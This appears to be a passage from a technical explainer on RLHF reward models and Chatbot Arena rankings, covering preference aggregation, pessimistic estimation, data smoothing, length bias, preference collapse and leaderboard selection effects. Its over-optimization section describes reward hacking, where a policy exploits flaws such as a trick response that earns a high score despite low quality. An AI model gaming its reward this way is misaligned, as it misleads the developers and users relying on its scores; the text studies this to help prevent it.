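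However, the average depends on who the annotators are and which responses they saw. It can favour bland answers over distinctive ones, and it ignores differences in what is at stake. Even average utility may be the wrong goal. Halpern and colleagues compare a response worth 2 to everyone with one worth 3 to half the population and 1 to the other half. Their averages are equal, but someone who cares about equality would choose the first. Anonymous pairwise comparisons give no basis for that choice because they cannot distinguish a divided population from an indifferent one.

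Recent proposals try to make the decision explicit. An, Nakshbandi and Du (2026), in *Differential Voting*, design losses that correspond to different voting rules, so that developers can choose one deliberately. *Adaptive Pluralistic Alignment* (2026) builds on low-rank reward models, in which one network produces several scores and each annotator has a personal mixture of them. Developers can then apply a voting rule to the annotators' estimated preferences. Halpern and others (2025) proposed fitting a small set of reward models whose combined choices match the observed win rates, which preserves the disagreement instead of averaging it.

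All of these methods assume that annotators have preferences worth aggregating. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that some answers reflect no underlying preference, and that developers should check for this before aggregating them. *Hidden Consensus* (2026) questions what a pooled preference measures when several responses to a prompt are acceptable.

Some disagreements can be resolved without a voting rule. The main difference between students who want to hear about the Pell Grant and those who don't is family income, which a chatbot can ask about. Once the answer is in the prompt, the reward model can score the same advice differently for each student. This doesn't work for a question such as whether a chatbot should help to write political satire, because people disagree about what it should do even for the same user.

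## How a well-fitted reward can produce a biased policy

Training a policy on fitted scores can go wrong even when annotators agree with one another, the Bradley-Terry model holds, and the scores are right on average. The policy moves towards the responses with the highest scores, and a response can score highly because it is good or because the fit overestimates it.

Suppose the true quality of 16 responses follows a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1, and each response's score is its true quality plus an independent normal error with the same mean and standard deviation. The response with the highest score has an average score of 2.5 but an average true quality of 1.25. Picking the maximum causes this overestimate, since each score on its own is unbiased. This is a separate problem from the small-sample bias of an estimated gap.

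The bias is worse when the reward model's errors are larger for some kinds of response than for others. Suppose the errors have a standard deviation of 0.5 for familiar kinds of response and 2 for unusual ones. Familiar responses with a score of 3 have an average true quality of 2.4, but unusual responses with the same score average only 0.6. Scores for unusual responses are also more spread out, so most of the highest-scoring responses are unusual.

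### An accurate fit and a bad choice

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed that this problem can persist however much data developers collect. They assumed a linear reward, $r(x, y) = \theta \cdot \phi(x, y)$. Here $\phi$ is a fixed list of $d$ features, such as the output of a language model without its last layer, and $\theta$ is a list of weights to estimate. Apart from a small term that covers feature directions missing from the comparisons, their bound for maximum likelihood is

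$$\sqrt{(\hat\theta - \theta^*)^\top \Sigma\, (\hat\theta - \theta^*)} \;\le\; \frac{C}{\rho} \sqrt{\frac{d + \log(1/\delta)}{n}}$$

with probability at least $1 - \delta$, where $\theta^*$ holds the true weights, $n$ is the number of comparisons and $C$ is a constant. The matrix $\Sigma$ averages the products of feature differences over the compared pairs, so the left-hand side is the root mean square error of the reward gaps on those pairs. The number $\rho$ is the Fisher information $p(1-p)$ of the most lopsided comparison that the limits on weights and features allow. If the largest possible gap rises from 2 to 6, the bound becomes about 43 times looser.

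The bound shrinks as $n$ grows, but it only covers the pairs that judges compared, in proportion to how often they compared them. Zhu and colleagues' counterexample has four responses:

| Response | Features | True reward | Fitted reward after one upset |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | (1, 1) | −0.9 | 1.46 |
| B | (1, 0) | −1.0 | 1.36 |
| C | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| D | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.10 |

Judges compare A with B in all but one of the $n$ comparisons, which determines the weight of the second feature very accurately. The remaining comparison, B against C, is the only evidence about the first feature. B wins it 27% of the time. When it does, the likelihood rises with the first weight, so the fit makes that weight as large as the limits allow, about 1.36 instead of −1. A greedy policy, which always gives the highest-scoring response, then gives A, whose reward is one unit lower than D's.

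The chance of this upset is 27% whether $n$ is a thousand or a million. The estimate still converges in the sense of the bound, because the bad weight affects only one of the $n$ pairs. At $n = 1{,}000$, that weight adds less than 0.006 to the mean squared error.

### Pessimistic maximum likelihood

The remedy is to choose by the lowest plausible reward. Pessimistic maximum likelihood keeps the same estimate but subtracts an allowance for uncertainty:

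$$\hat\theta \cdot (\phi(y) - v) \;-\; f \sqrt{(\phi(y) - v)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (\phi(y) - v)}.$$

Here $f$ is the error bound above, and $v$ is a reference point in feature space. Zhu and colleagues suggest using the most common feature vector in the data as $v$. A small ridge term makes $\Sigma$ invertible where necessary. The square root is large for responses that differ from the reference in ways the comparisons barely covered.

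In the example, with C as the reference, the square root is about 1 for D and about $\sqrt{n}$ for A and B. Since $f$ shrinks like $1/\sqrt{n}$, more data removes the allowance for D but not those for A and B. As long as the true weights are among the plausible ones, A's lowest plausible reward cannot exceed its true reward of −0.9. C scores zero, so the pessimistic policy chooses C at first and D once the data support it.

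In general, the pessimistic policy's loss is also guaranteed to shrink like $1/\sqrt{n}$, multiplied by a measure of how poorly the comparisons cover the best policy's responses. Poor coverage of bad responses does not weaken this guarantee. In simulations of the counterexample with 10 to 500 comparisons, the ordinary estimate's error fell steadily, but its greedy policy did not improve. The pessimistic policy's loss approached zero.

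The calculation needs fixed features, but a real reward model's features change during training. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical form of pessimism because it keeps the policy near the kinds of response in the data. It is a rough substitute, since the penalty depends on how rarely the reference policy gives a response, which may have little to do with how often judges compared similar responses.

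### Rankings as pairs or as a whole

Zhu and colleagues also compared InstructGPT's method of splitting rankings into pairs with the Plackett-Luce likelihood of the whole ranking. Both estimates converge to the true weights if the Plackett-Luce model holds, but the full-likelihood estimate has lower variance in large samples. In simulations with three random features, it also had a smaller error, and the difference was larger for rankings of nine responses than for rankings of four.

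For rankings of $K$ equally good responses, the size of the advantage has a simple formula. With $H_K = 1 + \tfrac12 + \dots + \tfrac1K$, the variance from splitting, divided by the variance from the full likelihood, is

$$\frac{4}{3} \cdot \frac{(K+1)(K - H_K)}{K(K-1)}.$$

This ratio is 1 for pairs, 1.06 for rankings of four and 1.14 for rankings of nine, so splitting rankings of nine into pairs wastes about an eighth of the data. But splitting relies only on the pairwise probabilities, so it still works if the Bradley-Terry model holds for pairs but Luce's axiom fails for larger sets.

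### Repeated training and iterative data smoothing

*Iterative Data Smoothing* (Zhu, Jordan and Jiao, 2024) illustrates the effect of rare comparisons with three responses, A, B and C, whose true rewards are 1, 0 and 0. Judges compare A with B 1,000 times and A with C once. C has a 27% chance of winning that comparison. If it wins, Ford's condition fails and C's estimated score is infinite.

Training approaches such an estimate gradually. Suppose each step changes a gap by 0.01 times the gradient of one comparison's loss. The pair with 1,000 comparisons gets close to its correct gap of 1 within a few passes through the data. The gap from the single comparison grows for as long as training continues, reaching only 0.44 after 100 passes, but 2.18 after 1,000 and 4.57 after 10,000.

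This helps explain why developers often train reward models for only one pass. Zhu and colleagues show that after a single gradient step from equal scores, the differences between responses' scores are proportional to the differences in their wins minus losses. A response that won its only comparison then scores far below one that won 730 and lost 270, although its win rate is higher. Stopping so early can also leave the score gaps too small between responses that have been compared many times.

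Iterative data smoothing allows longer training by changing the labels as well as the network. Each comparison starts with a label $y = 1$ for the observed result. After every pass, the label moves towards the network's own prediction:

$$y_{\text{new}} = (1 - b)\,y + b\,\sigma(g),$$

where $g$ is the fitted gap and $b$ sets the speed. With $b = 0.7$, a win that the network considered 60% likely gets a label of 0.72.

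For a pair that judges compared once, the gap and the label approach each other:

$$\frac{dg}{dt} = a\,(y - \sigma(g)), \qquad \frac{dy}{dt} = -b\,(y - \sigma(g)).$$

The gap therefore always equals $(a/b)(1 - y)$ and stops growing when $y = \sigma(g)$. The paper's simulation settings give $a/b = 1/6$ for a single comparison among 60, so the final gap is about 0.08. A pair with many comparisons has a much larger $a$, so its gap gets close to the right value before the labels have moved far.

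The method still depends on stopping training at a suitable time. If a pair has mixed results, the equations are stable only when the reward gap is zero and the labels are one half, so endless training would erase real differences too. In their neural network experiments, Zhu and colleagues restored the reward model after each pass to the version that performed best on separate validation data.

Those experiments used Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data, with a 6-billion-parameter reward model simulating the human judge. The ordinary loss began to overfit after one or two passes, while the test loss with smoothing kept falling. A policy trained on the ordinary reward model got worse by the judge's standard within a few thousand steps, but one trained on the smoothed model kept improving. The simulated judgments followed the Bradley-Terry model, so the errors came from limited data.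 Zhu and colleagues acknowledge that bias in human preferences may also contribute.

### Over-optimization

Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton made the best-known early measurements of this decline in 2022. As a policy moved further from its starting point, its fitted reward kept rising, but its true reward first rose and then fell. Researchers call this over-optimization, or reward hacking when the policy exploits a specific flaw in the reward.

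In the opening example, picking the highest-scoring response from a larger set always raises true quality, though by only half as much as the score. True quality falls only when very high scores indicate error more often than quality. Suppose 1% of responses contain a trick that earns a score of 10, although their true quality is −1, and the rest are as before. The table shows the averages when a program picks the highest-scoring of $n$ responses. The KL divergence from the original policy is at most $\log n - (n-1)/n$.

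| Responses $n$ | KL divergence | Average score | Average true quality |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.1 | −0.01 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 1.8 | 0.66 |
| 16 | 1.8 | 3.6 | 0.91 |
| 100 | 3.6 | 7.6 | 0.02 |
| 405 | 5.0 | 9.9 | −0.95 |

A test on 1,000 random pairs would barely reveal the flaw, because only about 2% of them would contain a trick, but selecting responses for high reward makes the trick common.

Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Bradley–Terry and Multi-Objective Reward Modeling Are Complementary*, ran a more recent test under harder conditions. They trained reward models on one dataset, Skywork, and took the prompts for optimization from another, Unified-Feedback. They optimized a 2-billion-parameter policy in two ways, by reinforcement learning and by picking the best of up to 405 responses. A separate 7-billion-parameter reward model, trained on all of Unified-Feedback, supplied the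 "gold" scores that stood in for true quality.

One defence, GRM, also trains the reward model to generate text, so that its internal representations stay useful for language. Training the policy on GRM's reward by reinforcement learning raised gold scores, but selecting more strictly among sampled responses lowered them. So a defence that works with one optimization method can fail with another.

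### Credit for length

Some flaws come from the data and not from chance. Suppose that annotators want informative answers and do not care about length. They choose the more informative answer 80% of the time, and in 70% of pairs it is also the longer one. The longer answer then wins

$$0.7 \times 0.8 + 0.3 \times 0.2 = 62\%$$

of comparisons. A reward model that could see only length would score the longer answer higher by $\log(0.62/0.38) \approx 0.49$. Statisticians call this omitted-variable bias: length gets credit for something that the model leaves out.

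Real reward models can also judge content, but imperfectly. If the network identifies the more informative answer correctly 75% of the time, and its mistakes are unrelated to length, the best fit adds 0.56 to the reward of the answer that looks more informative and 0.41 to that of the longer one. Length keeps most of its weight because it still helps predict the winner when the network misjudges content.

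These scores are correct as predictions, and more comparisons of the same kind would only confirm them. They become wrong when the policy makes answers longer without adding information. At $\beta = 0.1$, KL-penalized training multiplies the odds of a longer answer over an equally informative shorter one by $e^{4.1} \approx 60$. The same applies to bullet points, a confident tone or any other stylistic feature that tends to accompany good answers. It can also apply to features that annotators like, if they like them less than the fit implies.

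One correction, ODIN, trains separate reward functions for quality and length, so that developers can optimize quality alone. In Zhang and colleagues' test, gold scores rose modestly when ODIN picked the best of several responses, but fell when a policy was trained on its reward. They conclude that treating length as the only source of bias does not prevent reward hacking. The experiment measures the effect of the correction and leaves open how much credit length had received in the first place. (Developers of leaderboards make a similar adjustment for style.)

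### Training on comparisons and ratings together

Zhang and colleagues' own method adds information about specific qualities. Their reward model, SMORM, has one shared network with two output layers. The first gives an ordinary Bradley-Terry score $r$, and the second gives a list of scores $s$ for attributes such as correctness, coherence and verbosity. Training minimizes the sum of two losses:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r(x, y_c) - r(x, y_r)\big) \;+\; \lVert s(x', y') - a \rVert^2,$$

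where $a$ lists the ratings that response $y'$ received. The two losses can use different prompts and responses, so developers can combine a large set of comparisons with a smaller set of ratings. In the length example, ratings of informativeness would give the network a direct reason to represent what length had stood in for.

Combining the scores of two separately trained models also helped, as gold scores rose steadily in both tests. But when picking the best of several responses, this combination did worse than the ordinary Bradley-Terry model alone, because the model trained on the few available ratings was weak. SMORM outperformed every alternative in both tests. Its Bradley-Terry score worked about as well alone as when averaged with the attribute scores, which suggests most of the benefit came from the shared network.

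The comparisons improved the attribute scores in return. According to the version published at ICLR 2026, a 7-billion-parameter model trained this way outperformed a 70-billion-parameter baseline. That result concerns the accuracy of the scores, whereas the tests of over-optimization used a policy of only 2 billion parameters. The gold scores in those tests came from a model trained on human preferences, and that model may itself give too much credit to length.

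The paper proves that the average attribute score is at least $c\,r - \varepsilon$ for some constants $c$ and $\varepsilon$, so a high Bradley-Terry score guarantees a minimum level of rated quality. The theorem also assumes that the features are bounded, so the inequality always holds for a large enough $\varepsilon$. The guarantee is useful only if $\varepsilon$ is small, and the experiments are better evidence for the method.

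### Narrow answers from a perfect reward

Even a reward without any error can produce a policy much more one-sided than the people who supplied the comparisons. By the closed-form solution for the best policy, training multiplies the reference policy's odds between two responses by $e^{(r_1 - r_2)/\beta}$. If a fraction $p$ of comparisons favours the first response, the reward gap is $\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. With a reference policy that gives both equally often, the trained policy's odds are

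$$\left(\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/\beta}.$$

A 60–40 preference between two responses has odds of 1.5. At $\beta = 0.1$ the policy's odds are $1.5^{10} \approx 58$, so it gives the preferred response about 98% of the time.

| Preference | Policy at $\beta = 1$ | Policy at $\beta = 0.5$ | Policy at $\beta = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 51–49 | 51% | 52% | 60% |
| 60–40 | 60% | 69% | 98% |
| 80–20 | 80% | 94% | 99.9999% |

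In *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF*, Xiao, Li and colleagues (2024) point out a second distortion, which remains at $\beta = 1$. If the reference policy gives the less popular response 90% of the time, the trained policy gives the response that 60% of people prefer only 14% of the time. In the extreme case, which they call preference collapse, a response that the reference policy almost never gives stays almost absent, whatever people prefer.

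When researchers sampled pairs of responses, the reference policy usually made one vastly more probable than the other, while the reward model's preferences were more even. They suspect differences in length, because every additional word lowers a text's probability. However, these probabilities are for individual texts. A policy may often recommend tea in thousands of wordings, each of them improbable, so a large gap in probability between two texts doesn't imply a similar gap between the opinions they express.

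*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) instead attributes the bias to the goal of maximizing average reward, which the KL penalty only counteracts. The two explanations concern different distortions. Maximizing reward makes the policy more one-sided as $\beta$ falls, while the reference policy determines which responses start with an advantage. The 2026 paper divides each reward by the probability of the outcome, so that the policy produces outcomes in proportion to their rewards. Bradley-Terry scores have no natural zero, so with preference data this method would have to use the strengths $e^r$ instead.

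"Collapse" is too strong a word in one respect, because the best KL-penalized policy still gives some probability to every response the reference policy can give. *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) includes a short proof of this. But a response that 20% of people prefer can end up with a probability of one in a million, which few users would distinguish from zero.

### Matching preferences

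Xiao and colleagues replace the KL penalty with a bonus of $-\log \pi(y \mid x)$, which rewards variety. The best policy is then

$$\pi(y \mid x) = \frac{e^{r(x, y)}}{\sum_{y'} e^{r(x, y')}},$$

so a 60–40 preference produces a 60–40 policy. They prove that this is the only bonus with that property, apart from terms that do not affect the optimum.

Applied directly to language, it fails because almost all possible texts are nonsense. If one good answer scores 10 points above each of a million meaningless ones, the formula gives it a probability of only 2%. In their experiments, perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely next words that would leave a model as uncertain, was 2,344 for the small model OPT-1.3B with the new bonus and about 7 with the KL penalty. Xiao and colleagues therefore use the bonus only for text that the reference policy considers reasonably probable, and keep the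 KL penalty for the rest. With Llama-2-7B at $\beta = 1$, one version gave these results:

| | KL penalty | Conditional matching |
|---|---|---|
| Divergence from the reward model's preferences | 2.23 | 1.57 |
| Perplexity | 4.82 | 5.64 |
| Average response length | 108 | 254 |
| Entropy | 1.05 | 0.79 |

The divergence fell by 29%, and by 41% for OPT-1.3B. But the responses became more than twice as long, perhaps because $-\log \pi$ is larger for longer texts, so the bonus rewards length. Entropy, a measure of variety that appears to be averaged per word here, fell. The lower divergence therefore does not establish that users would see a wider range of answers.

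Matching preferences can also be undesirable, because reinforcement learning is supposed to favour the better answer, and a 60–40 split is often evidence of which answer is better. If 60% of annotators recognize the correct solution, a policy that matched them would give a wrong solution 40% of the time. Matching can do worse even on questions of taste. If 60% of users prefer coffee to tea, always suggesting coffee suits 60% of them, while suggesting coffee 60% of the time and tea otherwise suits only $0.6^2 + 0.4^2 = 52\%$.

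Xiao and colleagues accept part of this reply, since they ask for matching only on prompts that have no single correct answer. The case for matching is strongest when many people use the same model for ideas or to learn what others think, because a 98–2 policy would hide a large minority view. Developers usually train on both kinds of prompt with one value of $\beta$, so a value low enough to make the model reliably choose correct answers also makes it one-sided on matters of opinion.

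## Ranking language models with the same likelihood

The Bradley-Terry likelihood also ranks finished language models. On Chatbot Arena, a public website now called Arena, a visitor writes a prompt and reads answers from two models. The visitor can vote for either answer, call a tie or mark both as bad, as *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier* (2026) describes. The site chooses the two models and reveals their names only after the vote.

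The items are whole models, so one score has to summarize a model's answers to every kind of prompt. *Chatbot Arena* (Chiang, Zheng and colleagues, 2024) reports that the site had about 240,000 votes on more than 50 models by January 2024. These data resemble Bradley and Terry's tasting experiments more than a reward model's training data, because there are few items and voters can compare the same pair many times.

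### Elo ratings as gradient steps

The research organization LMSYS started the site in spring 2023. Zheng, Sheng and colleagues (2023), in *Chatbot Arena*, published its first leaderboard, which used the Elo ratings familiar from chess. Elo ratings are Bradley-Terry scores in different units. Let $R_i = 1000 + 173.7\,u_i$, where 173.7 is 400 divided by the natural logarithm of 10. Then

$$P(i \text{ beats } j) = \sigma(u_i - u_j) = \frac{1}{1 + 10^{(R_j - R_i)/400}}.$$

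A lead of 100 points means a 64% chance of winning, and a lead of 400 points means 91%.

Let $p$ be this predicted probability, and let $S$ be 1 if $i$ wins the latest vote and 0 if it loses. The log-likelihood of that vote is $S \log p + (1-S)\log(1-p)$. Its slope is $S - p$ with respect to $u_i$ and $-(S-p)$ with respect to $u_j$, so a gradient step of size $\eta$ raises $u_i$ by $\eta(S-p)$ and lowers $u_j$ by the same amount. In points, with $K = 173.7\,\eta$, this is the Elo update:

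$$R_i \leftarrow R_i + K(S - p), \qquad R_j \leftarrow R_j - K(S - p).$$

*Chatbot Arena and the Elo rating system* (bryanyzhu, 2024) reproduces the site's code, which set $K$ to 4, a step size of 0.023. With this setting, when two equally rated models meet, the winner gains 2 points, and a favourite with a 200-point lead loses 3 if beaten.

Each step uses only the latest vote, so the final ratings depend on the order of the votes. Suppose A and B start with equal ratings, A wins the first 50 votes and B wins the next 50. With $K = 4$, Elo leaves B about 66 points ahead, which predicts that B will win 59% of the time, although each has won half the votes. Elo ratings also keep fluctuating however many votes arrive. At the same $K$, a model's rating varies around its true value with a standard deviation of about 19 points, even if all its opponents have correct, fixed ratings. A smaller $K$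 reduces the fluctuation but makes new models' ratings climb more slowly.

In December 2023, LMSYS's *Chatbot Arena* (2023) announced a move from Elo ratings to maximum likelihood on all the votes at once. Elo gives recent games more weight, which makes sense for chess players because they improve and decline. LMSYS changed methods because most models do not change and the site had the complete record of votes. It had been averaging the Elo ratings over 1,000 random orders of the votes, which stabilized the scores but gave confidence intervals that were too wide. Maximum likelihood left the ranking almost unchanged, so its main benefit was more accurate intervals.

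### The current estimator

The site counts each tie as half a win and half a loss. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, describe an equivalent method that counts every win and loss twice and each tie as one win and one loss, as Zermelo's footnote implied.

Chiang and colleagues also weight each vote by the inverse of the probability that the site would show that pair:

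$$\max_u \sum_t \frac{1}{P(\text{pair}_t)} \log P(\text{result of vote } t).$$

A vote on a pair that the site shows 1% of the time counts ten times as much as a vote on a pair it shows 10% of the time. The weighted fit then estimates the scores that an even schedule would give, which matters when the Bradley-Terry model does not hold. In the earlier cyclic example, C would rank first under the uneven schedule with these weights, as it did under the even one.

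According to LMArena's *Leaderboard Policy*, models with higher scores or wider intervals appear more often, but weighting keeps the scores unbiased. The claim of unbiased scores is too strong, because weights cannot replace votes on pairs of models that were never compared, and they do not correct for changes in the prompts. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that the share of prompts in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. It also found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although it listed only 47 as retired. A retired model's score reflects only the prompts that users submitted while the site was still showing it.

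The usual standard errors come from the curvature of the log-likelihood, $H$, and assume that the model is true. Chiang and colleagues instead use the "sandwich" formula for the variance,

$$H^{-1} G\, H^{-1},$$

where $G$ adds up the squared slopes of the individual votes and so measures how much the votes actually vary. In an unweighted fit of a correct model, $G$ and $H$ agree on average and the formula reduces to $H^{-1}$. If the model is wrong, the intervals are still valid in large samples, but for the scores of the closest Bradley-Terry model. They give no indication of whether one score per model is enough.

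The sandwich formula helps when votes include ties. If two equally good models tie 30% of the time, their results vary less than coin tosses, and the true standard error is about 0.84 times the usual one. Doubling the weight of every vote would shrink the usual standard error by a factor of $\sqrt2$ without adding any information. The sandwich standard error would stay the same, because $H$ doubles and $G$ quadruples.

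Arena now publishes a "rank spread" next to each model's rank, giving the best and worst ranks the model could have. The best is one plus the number of models whose whole interval lies above the model's own. The worst is one plus the number of other models whose intervals extend above the bottom of the model's interval. If three models score 1458 ± 6, 1450 ± 5 and 1444 ± 4, the middle model's spread is first to third.

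### Adjusting for length and style

Voters may prefer an answer because it is long or neatly formatted, which is the same problem as length bias in reward models. In August 2024, Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, added terms for style to the regression:

$$P(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma\Big(u_A - u_B + \sum_k c_k z_k\Big).$$

Each $z_k$ compares the two answers on one feature, and the fit estimates its coefficient $c_k$ along with the scores. The features are length and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. For length, $z$ is the difference in token counts divided by their sum, so answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33, while answers of 500 and 520 differ by 0.02. Fang and colleagues point out that home advantage in sport fits the same framework.

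Suppose model A's answers are typically twice as long as B's and A wins 55% of the votes, a lead of 35 points. If the coefficient for length is 0.6, length alone accounts for $0.6 \times 0.33 = 0.2$ in log-odds, which is the whole lead, so the adjusted scores are equal. We can estimate the coefficient only because relative length varies from prompt to prompt. If each model always gave answers of one fixed length, we could not separate the effect of length from the models' scores.

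Length had by far the largest effect of the four features. After the adjustment, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini fell below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude 3 Opus and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. On hard prompts, Claude 3.5 Sonnet tied for first with the then-latest version of ChatGPT-4o, and Llama-3.1-405B rose to third. In 2025, LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?* added emoji and emotional tone to the features.

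The adjustment shows that style is associated with votes, but not how much of the association is undeserved. As Li and colleagues acknowledge, a worked explanation can make an answer both longer and better. Holding length constant then removes credit the model earned. They proposed randomized trials to separate the effects of style and quality.

### Picking the best of many variants

Developers can test unreleased versions of a model on the site under false names. If a developer publishes only the best score, that score is likely to be too high, even if every version is equally good. Singh and colleagues combined records of 2 million battles with a sample collected from the site between January and March 2025. They identified 27 private versions from Meta shortly before it released Llama 4, and 10 from Google. Several of the researchers work at Cohere, which has its own models on the leaderboard.

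The size of this bias is easy to calculate. The highest of ten independent, normally distributed estimates of the same score is on average 1.54 standard errors too high. The table converts this into points, assuming evenly matched opponents with known scores and no ties:

| Equally good variants | Bias in standard errors | Points, 1,000 votes each | Points, 3,000 votes each |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 6 | 4 |
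| 10 | 1.54 | 17 | 10 |
| 27 | 2.00 | 22 | 13 |
| 50 | 2.25 | 25 | 14 |

Singh and colleagues tested the effect by submitting the same model, Aya-Vision-8B, twice. It scored 1052 and 1069, and four other models ranked between the two entries. The intervals were about ±21 points, so chance could easily explain the 17-point difference. Two different versions of Aya-Vision-32B scored 1059 and 1097, and nine models ranked between them.

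The simulation in *The Leaderboard Illusion* gave much larger gains, but the paper reports their size inconsistently, as about 100 points from ten variants in one passage and about 50 from 20 in another. The organizers objected in *Feedback on Figure 7* that the result depended entirely on an arbitrary choice of variance. LMArena's *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* estimated the bias at about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. This agrees well with the table's figure of 14, which would fall to about 12 if 30% of votes were ties.

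Larger gains are possible if the variants' true scores differ. If those scores have a standard deviation of 30 points and the standard error is 10, the best of ten scores about 49 points above the average variant, and only 5 of those points are error. LMArena argues that it is good to help developers find their best model, but "best" here means most popular with Arena's voters. In April 2025 LMArena said that Meta should have made it clearer that its Llama 4 entry was a version customized for human preference (statement reproduced in Willison, 2025). It then added the publicly available version to the site.

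LMArena also replied that any developer may test several variants, and that the bias disappears as new votes arrive. It promised that if a developer had tested more than ten variants at once, it would mark the released model's score as provisional until that model had 2,000 fresh votes. If 2,000 earlier votes stay in the fit, the fresh votes only halve the bias. The software developer Simon Willison objected that an earlier reply from LMArena ignored the incentive to submit dozens of models and hide the weaker results. Singh and colleagues had recommended publishing every score and limiting each developer to, for example, three variants at a time.

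Under a policy updated in April, Arena (2026) requires a developer to confirm in writing that the tested model is identical to the one it will release. Arena removes the model if the two differ, or if the public cannot use it within two weeks of the score's publication. These rules prevent a developer from substituting another model, but by themselves they do not prevent it from choosing among variants.

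### Removing two votes

Huang and colleagues asked how few votes someone would have to remove to change the top-ranked model. There are too many small sets of votes to try them all, so they used the slope of the fitted scores with respect to each vote's weight to estimate the effect of removing it. They then removed the most influential votes and refitted the scores, which confirmed every change they report, though the search may miss smaller sets.

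On Chatbot Arena, removing 2 of 57,477 votes made two versions of GPT-4 swap first and second place. Both votes were losses by GPT-4-1106-preview, to models ranked 43rd and 45th. Such upsets strongly influence the fit, as confident mistakes do in reward model training.

| Data | Votes or games removed | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena, human votes | 2 of 57,477 | 0.003% |
| NBA basketball | 17 of 109,892 | 0.015% |
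| Chatbot Arena, language model as judge | 9 of 49,938 | 0.018% |
| Vision Arena | 28 of 29,845 | 0.094% |
| Search Arena | 61 of 24,469 | 0.25% |
| MT-bench, human votes | 92 of 3,355 | 2.7% |

The result for Chatbot Arena mainly shows that the top two models were almost tied. For a model with 5,000 votes, each contributing 0.2 units of information, removing a loss to an opponent 300 points weaker raises its score by about 0.15 points. Removing two such losses would therefore reverse a lead of at most about 0.3 points, which is far less than the width of a typical confidence interval. Removing two votes at random would almost never change the leader. Huang and colleagues attribute MT-bench's stability to its expert judges and 80 carefully designed questions. However, MT-bench also has only six models, and Huang and colleagues found that sensitivity depends on the gaps between scores.

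Huang and colleagues also found cases that near-ties do not explain, in which the confidence intervals identified a single leader but removing a small fraction of the votes left it sharing first place. Both results can hold because a confidence interval allows for random variation in the sample, whereas this test removes the votes that most affect the ranking.

### What outsiders can check

Anyone can repeat such tests because the organizers have published part of the voting data. LMArena has also released Arena-Rank, the code behind its leaderboards, so outsiders can adjust the weights, drop votes or add terms for style and see which ranks change. Outsiders usually can't test how much a reward model's rewards depend on a few labels, because developers rarely publish the comparisons they train these models on.

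When the same two models are compared many times, their fitted win rate can also be checked directly against the observed one. Pairs rarely repeat in reward model data, so a wrong prediction could be the reward model's error or an unusual choice by the annotator.

A public leaderboard can also collect more votes on models it has already ranked. In 2023, the LMSYS leaderboard scored the March version of GPT-4 at 1201 and the June version at 1152, but it had retired the March version when the June one arrived. The gap could have come from a real difference between the models, a change in voters or prompts, or a lack of shared opponents. LMSYS brought the March version back to compare the two directly, and after 1,000 new votes the older version was still performing strongly.

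The scores of variants that developers tested but never released are not public, so outsiders have to estimate the effect of selection by simulating it or by submitting their own models, as Singh and colleagues did.
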